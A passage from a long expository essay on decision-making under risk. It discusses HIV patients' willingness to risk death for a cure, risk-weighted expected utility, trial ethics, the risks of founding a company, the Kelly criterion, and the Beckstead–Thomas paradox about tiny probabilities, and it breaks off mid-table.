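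Murray, Kratka and colleagues (2019), in *What risk of death would people take to be cured of HIV*, asked 200 patients at two Boston hospitals to imagine a treatment that would kill some of the people who took it and cure the rest. The researchers presented this treatment as one that already existed, because patients in a trial might also accept risks for the sake of other people. The patients' average age was 52, and half of them had known about their infection for at least 19 years.

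The patients first considered two fixed risks of death, illustrated with a drawing of 100 figures. At a 1% risk, 73% said they would definitely or probably take the treatment, compared with 26% at a 99% risk. They then named the largest risk they would accept. The median was 10%, but 18% would accept no risk, about a quarter would accept 50% or more, and a tenth would accept 90% or more.

### Do the answers fit expected utility?

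The patients also rated their health on a scale from 0 (equivalent to death) to 100. On average, they expected to be at 77.7 in five years if they stayed on their drugs and at 89.1 if cured. If those ratings are utilities, a cure adds 11.4 points and death brings the rating to 0. The largest risk of death worth taking is then 11.4/89.1, or about 13%, which is close to the median answer.

The high answers are much harder to explain. An expected-utility maximiser would accept a 50% risk of death only if they thought a cure would double the value of their life, and a 90% risk only if they thought it would multiply that value by ten. Someone whose health score is 77.7 out of 100 can't think a cure would even double it. The patients who gave high answers also pull up the average, which must have been at least 19%.

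Some patients may have expected a cure to lengthen their lives, which a health rating for a single year leaves out. If a patient with average ratings expects to live 20 more years with HIV and 25 if cured, the largest acceptable risk rises from 13% to 30%. Most of the patients (59%) thought a cure would make them less likely to die in the next 20 years, but they weren't clearly willing to take more risk than the others.

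A better test of expected utility is whether patients who expected more benefit from a cure would also accept more risk. Under the formula, each extra point of expected improvement in health should raise the acceptable risk by about one percentage point. Murray and colleagues found a rise of only a quarter of a percentage point, and the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no link. Many people find the standard gamble confusing, so poor measurement could make a real link look weaker than it is.

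Other facts about the patients predicted their answers better. The table gives the change in the largest risk they would accept, in percentage points.

| Patient's situation | Before controls | After controls |
|---|---|---|
| Has a job | +12.7 | +15.0 |
| One step better off on a four-level scale | +7.2 | +6.2 |
| Puts the chance of serious side effects 10 points higher | +1.9 | +2.1 |
| Quality of life lower by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 | +8.7 | +5.0 (unclear) |
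| Feels one step more stigmatised on a five-level scale | −1.3 (unclear) | +2.7 (unclear) |

The quality-of-life score comes from five questions about things such as pain, anxiety and getting about. Before controls, patients with a worse quality of life would risk more, as Marta and Colin would lead us to expect. After controls, the link is too uncertain to rely on. CHIBE's *Study explores willingness to trade off years of life*, an interview published by a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, reports a similar finding from another study, in which patients' current quality of life influenced how willing they were to give up years of life for a cure.

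By contrast, patients with jobs and spare cash were more willing to take the risk, even though they should have had more to lose by dying. Perhaps they expected a cure to do more for them, or perhaps poorer patients had less trust in medicine. Noorman and colleagues describe a survey of 400 Americans with HIV in which people in the lowest income bracket were less willing to join almost every kind of cure study. People in poor health were more willing to join some kinds, including transplants of a donor's stem cells. Poverty and illness both leave a person with less to lose, so it is odd that only people in poor health were more willing. Distrust, or being unable to afford time off work, could explain the difference.

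### Fears about the drugs and fear of other people

A patient who thinks their drugs will fail has less to lose than their current health suggests. Patients in Boston gave median estimates of 30% for the chance that HIV drugs would stop working within 20 years and 50% for the chance of serious side effects. Those who gave higher estimates would accept more risk from a cure, at least before adjusting for other factors.

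Murray and colleagues think these fears are exaggerated. They cite a study of an early three-drug treatment in which fewer than 10% of patients ran out of effective drugs within ten years, and 90% of those who did were alive five years later. About a third of the Boston patients also thought a cure would greatly reduce their risk of a heart attack. One HIV drug may raise that risk, but by much less than the risks of death the patients were considering. A patient who accepts a dangerous treatment because of mistakes like these needs better information.

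Stigma is a harm that a cure might remove. Nearly four in five patients felt at least some stigma from people who knew they had HIV, and a third felt very or extremely stigmatised. Health ratings don't measure this, so the 13% figure may be too low for someone whom others shun. But patients who felt more stigmatised did not clearly accept more risk. In later interviews, one person who said stigma was their only reason for wanting a cure would accept just a 1% risk of death.

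### What people meant by a 99% risk

Some of the most startling answers came from confusion. Of the 179 patients who named a maximum risk, 24 contradicted something they had just said they would "definitely" do or not do. Murray and colleagues repeated part of their analysis without these 24 and got much the same results. But that check did not exclude patients who had contradicted a "probably" answer. While 26% said they would take the treatment at a 99% risk of death, only a tenth then named a maximum of 90% or more, which means that many of the 26% must have contradicted themselves.

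Kratka, Ubel and colleagues, in *HIV Cure Research*, asked 22 other patients the same questions in 2016 and then asked them to explain their answers. Six people would accept a risk of 99% or 100%, although two of them also answered 50%. Another six would accept no risk or less than 1%.

A few had misunderstood the question. aidsmap's *I'm prepared to die to be cured of HIV*, the fullest account of the interviews, describes one person who accepted a 100% risk of death and then looked forward to telling the world about being cured. Most of the others who accepted such risks were thinking of a trial that might kill them but lead to a cure for everyone else. One said, "I would volunteer to be the one to die if 99 could be cured." The researchers had asked only ten of the 22 about a trial, but several of the other 12 assumed there was one.

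AJMC's *Understanding why HIV-positive individuals would or would not risk their lives* reports that the researchers reject the idea that people who would take such risks simply don't understand them. That seems right for people whose reasons are altruistic. But a person's willingness to die to help find a cure doesn't show that they would risk death to take one that already exists, and the standard gamble counts their answer as if it did.

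Expected utility can allow for altruism, because utility covers everything a person cares about. Suppose that contributing to a cure is worth A points to the patient, whether or not they survive. The chance of survival at which they break even falls from 77.7/89.1 to (77.7 − A)/89.1. If A is 40, they can accept a 58% risk of death. To accept a 99% risk, they must value the contribution at about 77 points, almost as much as the rest of their own life with HIV, and only a few people care that much about anything.

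The interviews also contain both halves of the argument about having something to lose. One of the altruists said, "I feel I have nothing to lose." Someone else had accepted a 60% risk of death but then had doubts, "because I still have my life ahead of me". Yet aidsmap reports that people who would take high risks rated their quality of life as highly as people who wouldn't. (It also describes the risk-takers in the Boston survey as well educated. The survey's figures don't support that: more educated patients named slightly lower risks, though the difference could be chance.)

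### Saying yes and signing up

Fewer people join real studies than say they would. In a Dutch survey that Noorman and colleagues review, 67% of people with HIV said they would take part in cure research, but 43% did so when they had the chance. Those studies were far less dangerous than the Boston gamble, so the gap could be much wider for a treatment that might kill.

Willingness also falls as the risks become more concrete. Researchers need some patients to stop taking their HIV drugs, because they can't otherwise tell whether a treatment has controlled the virus. All 282 people in a Ghanaian survey were interested in cure research, but only 13% would stop their drugs for it. Of 20 people in Dutch interviews, 11 would stop briefly and only one would stop for longer. In *Social Engagement in HIV Cure (Research) in the Netherlands*, a man who wanted to take part hesitated because he might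 infect someone while off his drugs.

Relias Media's *Patients with HIV More Likely to Take Medication Described as ‘Cure’* reports that people were more willing to take a drug when researchers called it a cure, and one of the researchers worries that the word offers false hope. Murray and colleagues deliberately did not specify whether their imaginary cure would remove the virus or only make HIV drugs unnecessary.

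False hope does not seem to draw people into actual trials. amfAR's *Inside an HIV Cure Trial* describes ten people who joined one. Eight wanted to advance research, and only two thought they had a good chance of being cured. The rest were right to be doubtful. *Addressing the Conundrum of Risk/Benefit Assessment* (Henderson, Peay and colleagues, 2017) describes early cure trials, especially those in which patients stop their drugs, as having uncertain and possibly high risks and a minimal chance of helping the patient.

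Trials also recruit the people with the most to lose. In *'Well, It's the Risk of the Unknown… Right?'*, one clinician said that hardly any risk would be too much for a very ill patient, but that healthy patients whose drugs were working were the ideal participants. Research at the end of life avoids this problem because dying people have little left to lose. In *Willingness to participate in HIV research at the end of life (EOL)*, 71% of respondents with HIV said they would try a hazardous treatment to help find a cure if they had less than six months to live, compared with 41% of respondents without HIV. Both groups were considering the same prognosis, so the difference probably reflects how much they care about curing HIV.

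### A rule for bold and cautious people

Buchak sees three reasons why someone might join a trial that looks like a bad bet. They may value something besides their own health, such as the progress of research. They may overestimate the chance of success. Or, independently of their values and beliefs, they may give more weight to good outcomes than to bad ones, which expected utility theory does not account for.

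Under Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility, a gamble between a win and a wreck is worth

R + r(p)(W − R).

The worst the person can get is the wreck, and a win would be better by W − R. The risk function r gives this improvement a weight of r(p) when the chance of winning is p. The weight is 0 if a win is impossible and 1 if it is certain, and it never falls as p rises. If r(p) = p, the rule is ordinary expected utility. A bold person gives a small chance of the best result more weight than p, and a cautious person gives it less.

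The gamble breaks even when r(p) equals (S − R)/(W − R). With r(p) = √p for a bold person and r(p) = p² for a cautious one, this gives the following figures for Marta, Colin and an HIV patient with the average ratings.

| Attitude to risk | Chance of winning Marta needs | Chance Colin needs | Largest risk of death for the patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold, √p | 69% | 0.3% | 24% |
| Neutral, p | 83% | 5.6% | 13% |
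| Cautious, p² | 91% | 24% | 7% |

Boldness makes far more difference to Colin than to Marta. Under expected utility, he should refuse a gamble with a 1% chance of winning. If he instead weights chances by their square root, so that 1% counts as 10%, the gamble is worth 19 to him, more than his present 15, and he should accept. Marta should still refuse. She should accept only if she gives a 1% chance of winning a weight of at least 83%. It is hard to call that an attitude to risk, because it mostly ignores the chance of losing.

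The same problem arises with the Boston patients who said they would accept the highest risks. A patient with the average ratings who accepts a 50% risk of death must give an even chance of survival a weight of 87%. The bold person in Buchak's example gives an even chance a weight of 60%. Boldness may explain why one patient would accept a 20% risk and another only 10%, but the patients who would accept a risk of 90% or more must also have been altruistic, mistaken or confused.

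If Buchak is right, the standard gamble doesn't measure how bad an illness is. Suppose three patients would each accept up to a 10% risk of death to regain perfect health. Under her rule, the illness takes away about 5% of the value of perfect health for the bold patient, 10% for the neutral one and 19% for the cautious one. Researchers who assume expected utility would record 10% for all three.

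Buchak therefore suggests that researchers measure utilities in some other way and then use gambles to measure people's attitudes to risk. As a rough estimate from the Boston figures, if the health ratings are correct, the median patient gave a 90% chance of survival a weight of about 87%, which is slightly cautious. Buchak adds that researchers should ask about gambles with health, since people who take risks with money may avoid them with their health. They should also ask which starting point a patient endorses. A patient can see a cure as a gain over life on the drugs or as the recovery of something lost at diagnosis, and the flood victims and game-show contestants showed that this difference can change the choice.

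### Can a bold person keep to a plan?

The main objection to rules like Buchak's is that people who follow them may make plans they won't carry out. Suppose a trial has one place for every ten volunteers and fills it by lottery. Whoever gets the place has an even chance of being cured or seriously harmed. Marta is bold and weights probabilities by their square root.

If she enters the draw, she has a 5% chance of the wreck, a 90% chance of keeping her present life and a 5% chance of the win. With three results, Buchak's rule starts from the worst and adds each step up, weighted by the chance of getting at least that far. The draw is worth

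10 + √0.95 × 75 + √0.05 × 15 = 86.5.

That is more than 85, so she enters. If her name comes up, however, the gamble is worth only 10 + √0.5 × 90, or 73.6, so she drops out. Had she paid an entry fee worth one point, she would have been certain to lose that point and gain nothing, even though her values and attitude to risk never changed.

Someone who maximises expected utility can't fall into this trap. At even odds, the treatment is worth 55 to Marta, so a one-in-ten chance of getting it would lower the value of her prospects by three points, and she would not enter.

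If Marta foresees that she will drop out, she can avoid the loss by not entering and keeping her fee. She could also enter and make herself go through with it, and some philosophers think a rational person should be able to stick to a plan that was good when they made it. That sounds sensible for a trip to the casino, but it is much less attractive for someone in a hospital bed who now thinks the treatment is a bad bet. The objection seems to show that bold people need to plan carefully, which is a drawback of Buchak's theory but hardly proof that boldness is irrational.

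### Is each added point of risk equally bad?

Each added percentage point of risk lowers expected utility by the same amount. For a patient with the average Boston ratings, raising the risk of death from zero to 1% lowers it by 0.89 points, and so does raising the risk from 50% to 51%.

Many people don't choose that way. In an example the economist Maurice Allais introduced in 1953, people choose between a sure $1 million and a lottery with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many take the sure million. But when offered a 10% chance of $5 million or an 11% chance of $1 million, many of the same people choose the chance at $5 million. In both cases, trying for the larger prize adds one percentage point to the chance of getting nothing. People mind that point more when it raises the chance from 0 to 1% than from 89% to 90%.

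No set of utilities makes both choices maximise expected utility. Buchak's rule allows both, for example if r(p) = p² and the three results have utilities of 0, 10 and 15.

Stefánsson argued in 2020 that people can reasonably treat risks of death in the same uneven way. His main case is about how much someone would pay to reduce their existing risk of death, but a trip to the theatre illustrates the idea. News that a performance might be cancelled is worse for someone who was certain it would go ahead than for someone who already knew it might not.

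Stefánsson and Bradley (2019), in *What Is Risk Aversion?*, explain this by saying that people have desires about chances as well as results, so a patient can value being safe in itself. Expected utility theory leaves this out because it assumes that the earlier chance of a result no longer matters once the result is known. Stefánsson and Bradley don't think rationality requires this assumption. In *How Valuable are Chances?*, they prove that combining it with the widely accepted principle that people should match their confidence to the known chances makes every added point of risk count the same.

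Their view implies that someone who cares about chances in themselves may value a two-stage gamble differently from a single gamble with the same overall odds. Stefánsson accepts this implication, but a defender of expected utility can object that a person who is equally likely to die either way should not care how many stages the gamble has.

Stefánsson's argument might help explain both the most and the least cautious answers in Boston. Patients who refused any risk may have minded the first step away from safety more than the steps after it. Patients who expected their drugs to fail already saw themselves as in danger, so a little more danger may have mattered less to them. But nobody in their fifties starts with zero risk of dying, and expected utility theory can also explain the answers of patients who feared their drugs would fail. A life that may soon get worse is worth less, so they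 had less to lose.

Stefánsson and Bradley share Buchak's worry that expected utility theory confuses a dislike of risk with the value of the prizes. But they disagree with her use of a separate risk function, which treats an attitude to risk as something other than a desire. Bottomley and Williamson (2023), in *Rational risk‐aversion*, also think expected utility theory forbids reasonable choices, but they don't think Buchak's theory handles risk adequately either.

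### Who should decide whether a risk is worth taking?

Before a trial can begin, an ethics committee has to judge whether its benefits justify its risks. Buchak objects to committees deciding on behalf of an imaginary "reasonable person". Doctors don't tell patients how to weigh a long life against an active one, because there is no single right answer, and she thinks the same is true of weighing how life goes if a gamble fails against how it goes if it succeeds. On her view, a long shot can be in a bold person's interests even when its expected utility is low.

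Under her proposal, the committee would ask whether some reasonable people would want to join the trial, and the researchers would then turn away volunteers who are too cautious for it. This screening would make the proposal stricter than current practice in one respect. A trial that suits the average reasonable person can be a bad choice for a timid one, and a committee that has already approved the risks may not notice.

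Suppose a researcher enrolls a hundred people in Colin's position, all as bold as the square-root rule makes them, in a trial with a 1% chance of the win. Each is right to join by their own standards. But on average one of them will rise to 100 and 99 will fall to 10, so their average welfare will drop from 15 to 10.9. Buchak replies that no one lives the average life, and that what matters is how each person fares by their own standards. That is a fair answer to someone who cares only about totals, but the researcher still has reason to worry, because she knows beforehand that almost every volunteer will end up worse off and regret having joined.

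She also considers whether dangerous trials would place an unfair burden on groups who like risk, such as men or perhaps people with HIV. She answers that these groups also get the chance of a benefit, and that a taste for risk, unlike the need for a ruinous loan to feed a family, doesn't come from injustice. This answer holds for people who are bold by temperament, but Colin is willing to gamble mainly because his life is bad, and improving it would remove most of that willingness. In Boston, at least, the patients who would accept the most risk were generally better off, so poverty probably didn't drive them.

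Steel, in *Risks, Benefits, and Taking Participants’ Values Seriously*, reaches a similar conclusion by appealing to altruism. He thinks one of the main purposes of ethics review is to stop people from joining studies by mistake, since research is hard to understand. He thinks reviewers should not correct volunteers' values, and that a committee goes wrong if it bars noble people from doing noble things. For a very risky trial, the committee could require long conversations about what volunteers care about, and even a test of whether they understand the trial. It should reject the trial only if no such safeguard would work.

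These checks would have caught many of the problems in the surveys, such as the person who expected to survive a 100% risk of death. They might also lead some altruists to help in other ways. Steel imagines one volunteer who values a cure as a symbol, even if few people could ever use it, and another who wants to help as many people with HIV as possible. The second might do more good by volunteering at an HIV service than by joining a trial.

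Altruism is clearly a value, but Makins (2023) points out in *Patients, doctors and risk attitudes* that whether boldness is one depends on the dispute between Buchak and her critics. If an attitude to risk is a desire, doctors have the same reason to respect it as any other desire. If it is only a way of making decisions, as Buchak holds, it may be more like a habit of deciding quickly or writing lists, which no one thinks a doctor must copy.

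Makins proposes that doctors follow the attitude to risk that a patient endorses on reflection. He describes a habitual gambler who wishes he were more careful, and a timid person who regrets always playing safe. A doctor who chose for them as they usually choose for themselves would let them down. But doctors can't easily find out what a patient would endorse on reflection. A doctor who appeals to it to overrule the patient's actual choice also comes close to the paternalism Makins wants to avoid.

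This is less of a problem in a trial, where volunteers make the choice themselves and can generally withdraw whenever they like, so Marta could enter the draw and later change her mind. That protects her from a risk she no longer wants, but only until she takes the treatment.

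## Employees who leave a secure job to found a company

A founder can usually back out later than a patient who takes a dangerous cure can. If the company fails, the founder can look for another job, which may be nearly as good as the one they left. Quitting to found a company therefore looks like the milder gamble for someone whom employers want. But even founders backed by professional investors have a poor chance of a large payout.

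### What founders earned

*The Burden of the Nondiversifiable Risk of Entrepreneurship* (Hall and Woodward, 2010) covers 20 years of founders who had raised venture capital, money from funds that buy shares in young companies. These founders accept a below-market salary and hope for a large payout when the company goes public or another firm buys it. The payout averaged $5.8 million, but almost three quarters of the founders received nothing and a few received more than a billion dollars.

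Hall and Woodward then calculated the guaranteed sum, on top of a risk-free salary, that would be worth as much as founding a company. For a founder with a coefficient of relative risk aversion of two, this sum was only slightly more than zero.

The coefficient of relative risk aversion measures how quickly extra money loses its value as a person gets richer. It is 0 for someone who values every dollar equally and 1 for someone with logarithmic utility. At 2, utility is minus one divided by wealth, so it can never rise above zero. A person with $1 million and a coefficient of 2 would lose as much utility by losing half their money as they could gain from an unlimited fortune, so they should refuse any coin flip that could halve their wealth, however large the prize.

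A simplified example shows how much savings matter. Suppose a founder gives up $150,000 in pay for a 75% chance of nothing, a 24% chance of $3 million and a 1% chance of $508 million. The average payout is $5.8 million, as in the study. The table gives the certain gain or loss that would be worth as much to the founder as starting the company.

| Savings | Coefficient of 0 | Coefficient of 1 | Coefficient of 2 |
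|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | Gain of $5.65 million | Loss of $53,000 | Loss of $134,000 |
| $1 million | Gain of $5.65 million | Gain of $302,000 | Gain of $59,000 |
| $5 million | Gain of $5.65 million | Gain of $704,000 | Gain of $399,000 |

Most of the average payout comes from the 1% chance of $508 million, which is worth very little to a cautious person. If the top prize were $50 million instead, the average payout would fall by almost $4.6 million, but the venture's value to the founder with $1 million and a coefficient of two would fall by only about $200. That founder cares mainly about the 75% chance of losing $150,000. The founder with $200,000 should decline the venture even with logarithmic utility, because failure would leave them with a quarter of their savings.

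Investors can accept such odds because they spread their money over many companies. If 20 founders, each with an independent one-in-four chance of a payout, agreed to share their payouts equally, the average payout would stay the same and the chance that they all got nothing would be 0.3%. But each founder would keep just a twentieth of what their own company paid them, and might not work as hard.

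### Going back to a job

The table includes only savings, but a founder who can return to a good salary can also rely on future earnings. If those earnings are worth another $800,000, the founder in the top row is in the same position as the one in the second row, and the venture becomes worthwhile.

Earlier studies concluded that founders earn less than similar employees and bear more risk. In *Experimentation and the Returns to Entrepreneurship*, Manso (2016) argues that these studies got the returns wrong because they ignored the value of trying an idea and dropping it if it fails. Someone who earns little from a business for a year and then goes back to work has lost part of one year's income, but a survey taken during that year makes the loss look permanent.

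Manso followed more than 5,000 Americans between 1979 and 2012. *The Unexpected Payoff of Failure* (Alsever, 2016) reports that most of those who tried self-employment went back to a salaried job within two years and suffered no pay penalty. Those who lasted longer went on to earn 10% to 20% more than their peers, but they may have been unusually able and might have earned more anyway.

Several other studies, cited in *Does Career Risk Deter Potential Entrepreneurs?* (Gottlieb, Townsend and Xu, 2016), found that experience of running a business raises later wages by less than experience in a job does. Founders with venture capital seem to do better. *Failing Just Fine* (2023) reports that they return to jobs about three years more senior than those of peers who had similar degrees, first jobs and jobs just before the founders left. Even founders whose companies failed got more senior jobs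 than their peers. But the founders had been rising faster than others before they left, so they might have reached the same positions by staying.

The terms on which a founder can return to employment matter a great deal. Suppose Marta has 40 working years left and her present life is worth 85. A successful company would raise that to 100, and a failing one would lower it to 60 for as long as she ran it.

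| If the company is failing | Chance of success Marta needs |
|---|---|
| She can never go back to a job | 62.5% |
| She goes back after a year, to a life worth 80 | 27% |
| She goes back after a year, to a life worth 85 | 4% |

In the bottom row, she loses 25 points for one year out of 40 if she fails, which lowers her average by about 0.6 points. She can reasonably take a long shot because she gives up so little to find out whether it will work. In the middle row, a lasting drop of five points is enough to rule out most long shots.

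*Keeping options open* (Catherine, 2022) estimates that a new founder's option to return to paid work is worth 6.4 times the average net wage, or €136,000 in 2018. The estimate comes from a model fitted to French records of founders who created jobs. Much of the option's value comes from people not knowing how good they are at running a business until they try.

When founders can return to paid work, more uncertainty can make founding a company more attractive. An employee earning €30,000 a year might be equally likely to find that a business earns €20,000 or €40,000. If they keep a good business and return to their job after a bad one, they can expect to earn €35,000 a year. If the business could instead earn nothing or €60,000, that average rises to €45,000. Catherine therefore rejects the idea that risk discourages people from founding companies.

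That seems too strong for people with few savings, who may not be able to pay their rent while they find out. Money also doesn't fully explain why people found companies. In Catherine's model, founders behave as if running a company gave them another €8,250 a year in benefits that don't appear in the accounts. These could include independence, but overconfidence would produce the same behaviour.

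### When the old job stays open

Gottlieb and colleagues used a change in Canadian law to test whether career fears stop people from founding companies. Mothers who gave birth on or after 31 December 2000 could take a year's leave and return to their old jobs, while those who gave birth a day earlier had only about 30 weeks in the average province. The researchers used census records to compare first-time mothers on either side of the date. They made the same comparison for fathers, who rarely took leave, to account for anything else that changed at the new year.

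Five years later, mothers with the longer leave were 1.9 percentage points more likely to get most of their income from self-employment. Only 4.2% of all the mothers did, so this is an increase of about 45%, though the margin of error runs from 11% to 80%. The mothers could hardly have arranged to qualify, because they were already pregnant when the provinces announced the longer job protection, in November 2000 at the earliest.

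The details fit the idea that the women were using their leave to try out a business safely. The effect was concentrated among women from industries where people who leave to found a company take a large pay cut if they return. The new businesses also tended to be in industries where starting up is cheap, or where failure is common and a trial therefore reveals a lot. One Canadian founder called her maternity leave "my security blanket".

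The reform also doubled the period of paid leave, to 50 weeks at 55% of normal pay up to a limit. Gottlieb and colleagues found that extending pay alone made little difference, but they can't rule out that job protection works only when people also have some income. New mothers may also differ from other employees. Sweden has a more direct policy, which gives workers up to six months of protected leave to start a business.

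France insured founders who had already lost their jobs. Until 2001, unemployed people who started a business lost their benefits, even if the business then failed. *Can Unemployment Insurance Spur Entrepreneurial Activity?* (Hombert, Schoar and colleagues, 2020) studies a reform that let founders keep their claim to benefits for up to three years and topped up their income to the level of those benefits. A founder entitled to €1,200 a month would get €700 from the state if the business brought in €500, and nothing if it brought in €2,000.

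This support is almost pure insurance. It helps only people who don't know how their business will do and dislike the risk, because those sure to earn more than their benefits gain nothing from it, and those sure to earn less have no reason to start a business. Gottlieb and colleagues report that the number of firms started by unemployed people rose from 5,660 to 8,966 a month. Because France's economy was changing at the same time, Hombert and colleagues compared industries. New registrations rose by 14 percentage points more in industries where one-person businesses had been most common than in industries where they had been least common.

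The new firms survived and grew about as well as earlier ones, which suggests that insurance did not attract people with worse ideas. They took business from small existing firms, which lost almost as many jobs as the new firms created. However, the new firms produced about €7,000 more per worker each year than the firms they displaced.

These studies help explain why a secure person can be better placed to gamble than a poor one. Marta needed an 83% chance of winning to accept a gamble that would leave her destitute if she lost, but she needs only a 4% chance of success to found a company if she can return to her old job. Colin has no job to return to, and his debts would grow during a year without pay. A public safety net gives him some of the protection that Marta gets from her savings and her employer.

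### How much to stake

Founding a company usually takes all of a person's working time, but people can sometimes risk less. An employee can build a business in the evenings, and an investor can choose how much to put in. In 1956 John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, worked out what share of wealth a gambler should stake on a favourable bet that they can repeat many times.

Suppose each bet wins b times the stake with probability p and loses the stake with probability q = 1 − p. The gambler stakes the same fraction f of their wealth every time, so a win multiplies wealth by 1 + fb and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. In the long run a share p of the bets win, and the logarithm of wealth grows on each bet by an average of

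g = p ln(1 + fb) + q ln(1 − f).

Growth is fastest where a slightly larger stake would add as much through wins as it takes away through losses:

pb/(1 + fb) = q/(1 − f).

Multiplying out gives pb − pbf = q + qbf. Because p + q = 1, this simplifies to pb − q = bf, so

f = (pb − q)/b.

The numerator of the Kelly fraction is the average profit per dollar staked. A bet with a 1% chance of winning 150 times the stake has an average profit of 1.5 − 0.99, or 51 cents. That is a high return, but the Kelly fraction is only 0.51/150, or 0.34%, so someone with $100,000 should stake $340.

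Repeatedly staking too much on a good bet can lose money. If 10 out of 1,000 such bets win, a gambler who stakes 0.34% of their current money each time more than doubles it. One who stakes 1% each time loses more than half, because the 990 losses cost more than the 10 wins bring in. The largest stake that doesn't shrink the gambler's money in the long run is just under 0.8%.

The Kelly formula can also be written f = p − q/b, so the fraction to stake, f, is always smaller than p, the chance of winning. Under this formula, a 1% chance never justifies staking more than 1% of one's wealth, however large the prize.

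Repeatedly staking everything is ruinous even at much better odds. Suppose a bet has a 60% chance of doubling the stake and otherwise loses it. A gambler who bets everything ten times in a row has a 0.6% chance of ending with 1,024 times their starting money and a 99.4% chance of ending with nothing. The average outcome is still about 6.2 times the starting amount, because the rare winner ends up with so much. The Kelly fraction for this bet is 20% of the gambler's money, so they still have money to bet after every loss.

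If each company takes five years, a founder can start about eight in a career. With a one-in-four chance of a payout each time, the founder would have only a 10% chance of never getting one. But a founder who puts all their savings into the first company may be unable to start a second.

The main objection to Kelly's rule is that it suits only people with logarithmic utility. With enough bets, a Kelly gambler will almost certainly end up richer than someone who always stakes a different fraction, but the economist Paul Samuelson pointed out that this does not mean the Kelly gambler has the highest expected utility. A person who values every dollar equally should stake everything each time. Over ten even-money bets with a 60% chance of winning, that multiplies wealth by 6.2 on average, compared with only 1.5 under Kelly's rule. A person with a relative risk aversion coefficient of two should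 stake just 0.15% on the bet with a 1% chance of winning, less than half of what Kelly recommends.

Samuelson was right, and the rule is best treated as advice for people whose utility is roughly logarithmic. Still, hardly anyone would accept a 99.4% chance of ruin for the sake of a high average. Do Nascimento (2019) surveyed 67 Brazilian psychology students for *The Time Importance for Prospect Theory*, and all but one said they would rather lose half of everything they owned than toss a coin to lose all or nothing. Prospect theory's usual formulas predict the opposite. Do Nascimento thinks people imagine repeating the gamble, but dread of destitution would explain the answers just as well. The students also had nothing at stake.

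### Having enough

In the same survey, 96% of the students preferred a sure $10 million to a 5% chance of $200 million. Concave utility alone can explain this. In the 1980s, the philosopher Michael Slote made the bolder claim that a rational person who has enough may turn down something they agree would be better for them. For example, someone who has had a good lunch may decline a snack they would enjoy because they are fine as they are. Slote called this satisficing, a term he took from the economist Herbert Simon.

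Suppose Marta's life now rates 85. If she leaves her job to found a company, she has a 90% chance of raising that to 100 and a 10% chance of wrecking her life, which would lower it to 10. The gamble has an expected value of 91, so she should accept it according to expected utility theory. On Slote's view, she could decline because 85 is enough.

The usual reply is that Marta has a reason to choose the better prospect and no reason to choose the worse one. If she declines because founding a company would be exhausting, or because she would miss her colleagues, the utilities should include those drawbacks, and the gamble may be worth less than 91. If she thinks nothing beyond 85 would improve her life, then the win is also worth 85, and she maximises utility by refusing any risk of the wreck. She does not need a special permission to settle for less in either case.

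This reply accounts for most contented people, probably including the one who declines the snack. It is less convincing when the better prospect is a gamble. If Marta took the gamble, she would get a life worth either 100 or 10, so she isn't turning down a life worth 91, which is only the average. If she says that a good life is enough and that she won't bet it on a better one, she is giving a reason, though Buchak would describe it as an attitude to risk.

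A person can be satisfied only on their own behalf, but a founder's family also bears the losses. Suppose Marta has a child whose life is worth 80. A successful company would raise that to 85, and a failed one would lower it to 50 because the family would have to sell its home. The gamble breaks even for the child only at an 86% chance of success (30/35), even if Marta could return to her old job and would need only a 4% chance for herself. The child didn't choose the gamble and may not share her taste for risk.

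Dependants can also be a reason to gamble. If Marta's salary didn't cover her child's medical care, having enough for herself would hardly be a reason to turn down a good chance of a higher income. More often, though, a parent can make the gamble safer by keeping the home and the emergency savings out of the company. The Canadian mothers all had a small child to support, and more of them went into business when they had a job to go back to.

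## The devil's offer: a good year traded for a tiny chance of an immense life

Even a billion dollars can improve a founder's life only so much. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a prize that can grow without limit. God tells a dying person that there is no afterlife, but gives them a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten happy years with a probability of 0.999 and otherwise nothing. The person accepts, and keeps accepting as the devil makes more offers, each of which multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Within an hour they have made 50,000 trades.

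| Trades made | Happy years on the ticket | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 100 | 99.8% |
| 693 | 10^693 | 50% |
| 2,302 | 10^2,302 | 10% |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | about 2 in 10^22 |

Predictably, the person dies that night. Yet it is hard to say which trade was the mistake. Each one multiplied the prize by ten and cut the chance of getting it by only a thousandth, so each ticket was worth 9.99 times as many expected years of happy life as the one before.

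Beckstead and Thomas prove that there are only three ways to respond to offers like these. A reckless person would give up any sure thing for any chance, however small, of a large enough finite prize. For example, they would trade 100 more happy years for a one-in-a-trillion chance of some immensely long life. A timid person sometimes refuses to accept a slightly lower chance of winning, no matter how much larger the prize would be. Anyone who is neither reckless nor timid has to reject transitivity, the rule that someone who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C.

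The proof starts with someone who is not timid, and who will therefore always accept a slight cut in the chance of winning if the prize grows enough. A long series of such cuts can bring the chance below one in a trillion, or any other figure above zero. If each ticket is better than the one before and transitivity holds, the last ticket is better than the first, which is recklessness. Temkin's row of incomes also reached an unwelcome conclusion by small steps, but there one could look for the point where poverty begins, whereas probability has no natural boundary between high and low.

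Giving up transitivity lets the person approve of every trade and still prefer the original year to the final ticket. But then they should also be willing to pay a dollar to swap the final ticket for the year, and the devil could repeat the whole sequence until they ran out of money. Beckstead and Thomas are not inclined to give up transitivity, though they think their argument could reasonably make someone more confident in that response.

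### A ceiling on how good a life can be

The most natural reason to be timid is that utility is bounded, so no number of happy years can be worth more than a certain amount. In *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2020), an earlier version of their paper, Beckstead and Thomas mention boredom as a possible cause of such a bound. They doubt that happy years would lose value this way, but the philosopher Bernard Williams argued for something similar in 1973.

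Suppose that dying tonight has a utility of 0 and n more happy years have a utility of 100n/(n + 99). One year is then worth 1 point, 100 years are worth about 50, and any number of years is worth less than 100.

| Trades made | Happy years | Utility if the ticket works | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 100 | 50.25 | 50.15 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 99.02 | 98.62 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 99.90 | 99.40 |
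| 6 | 1,000,000 | 99.99 | 99.39 |

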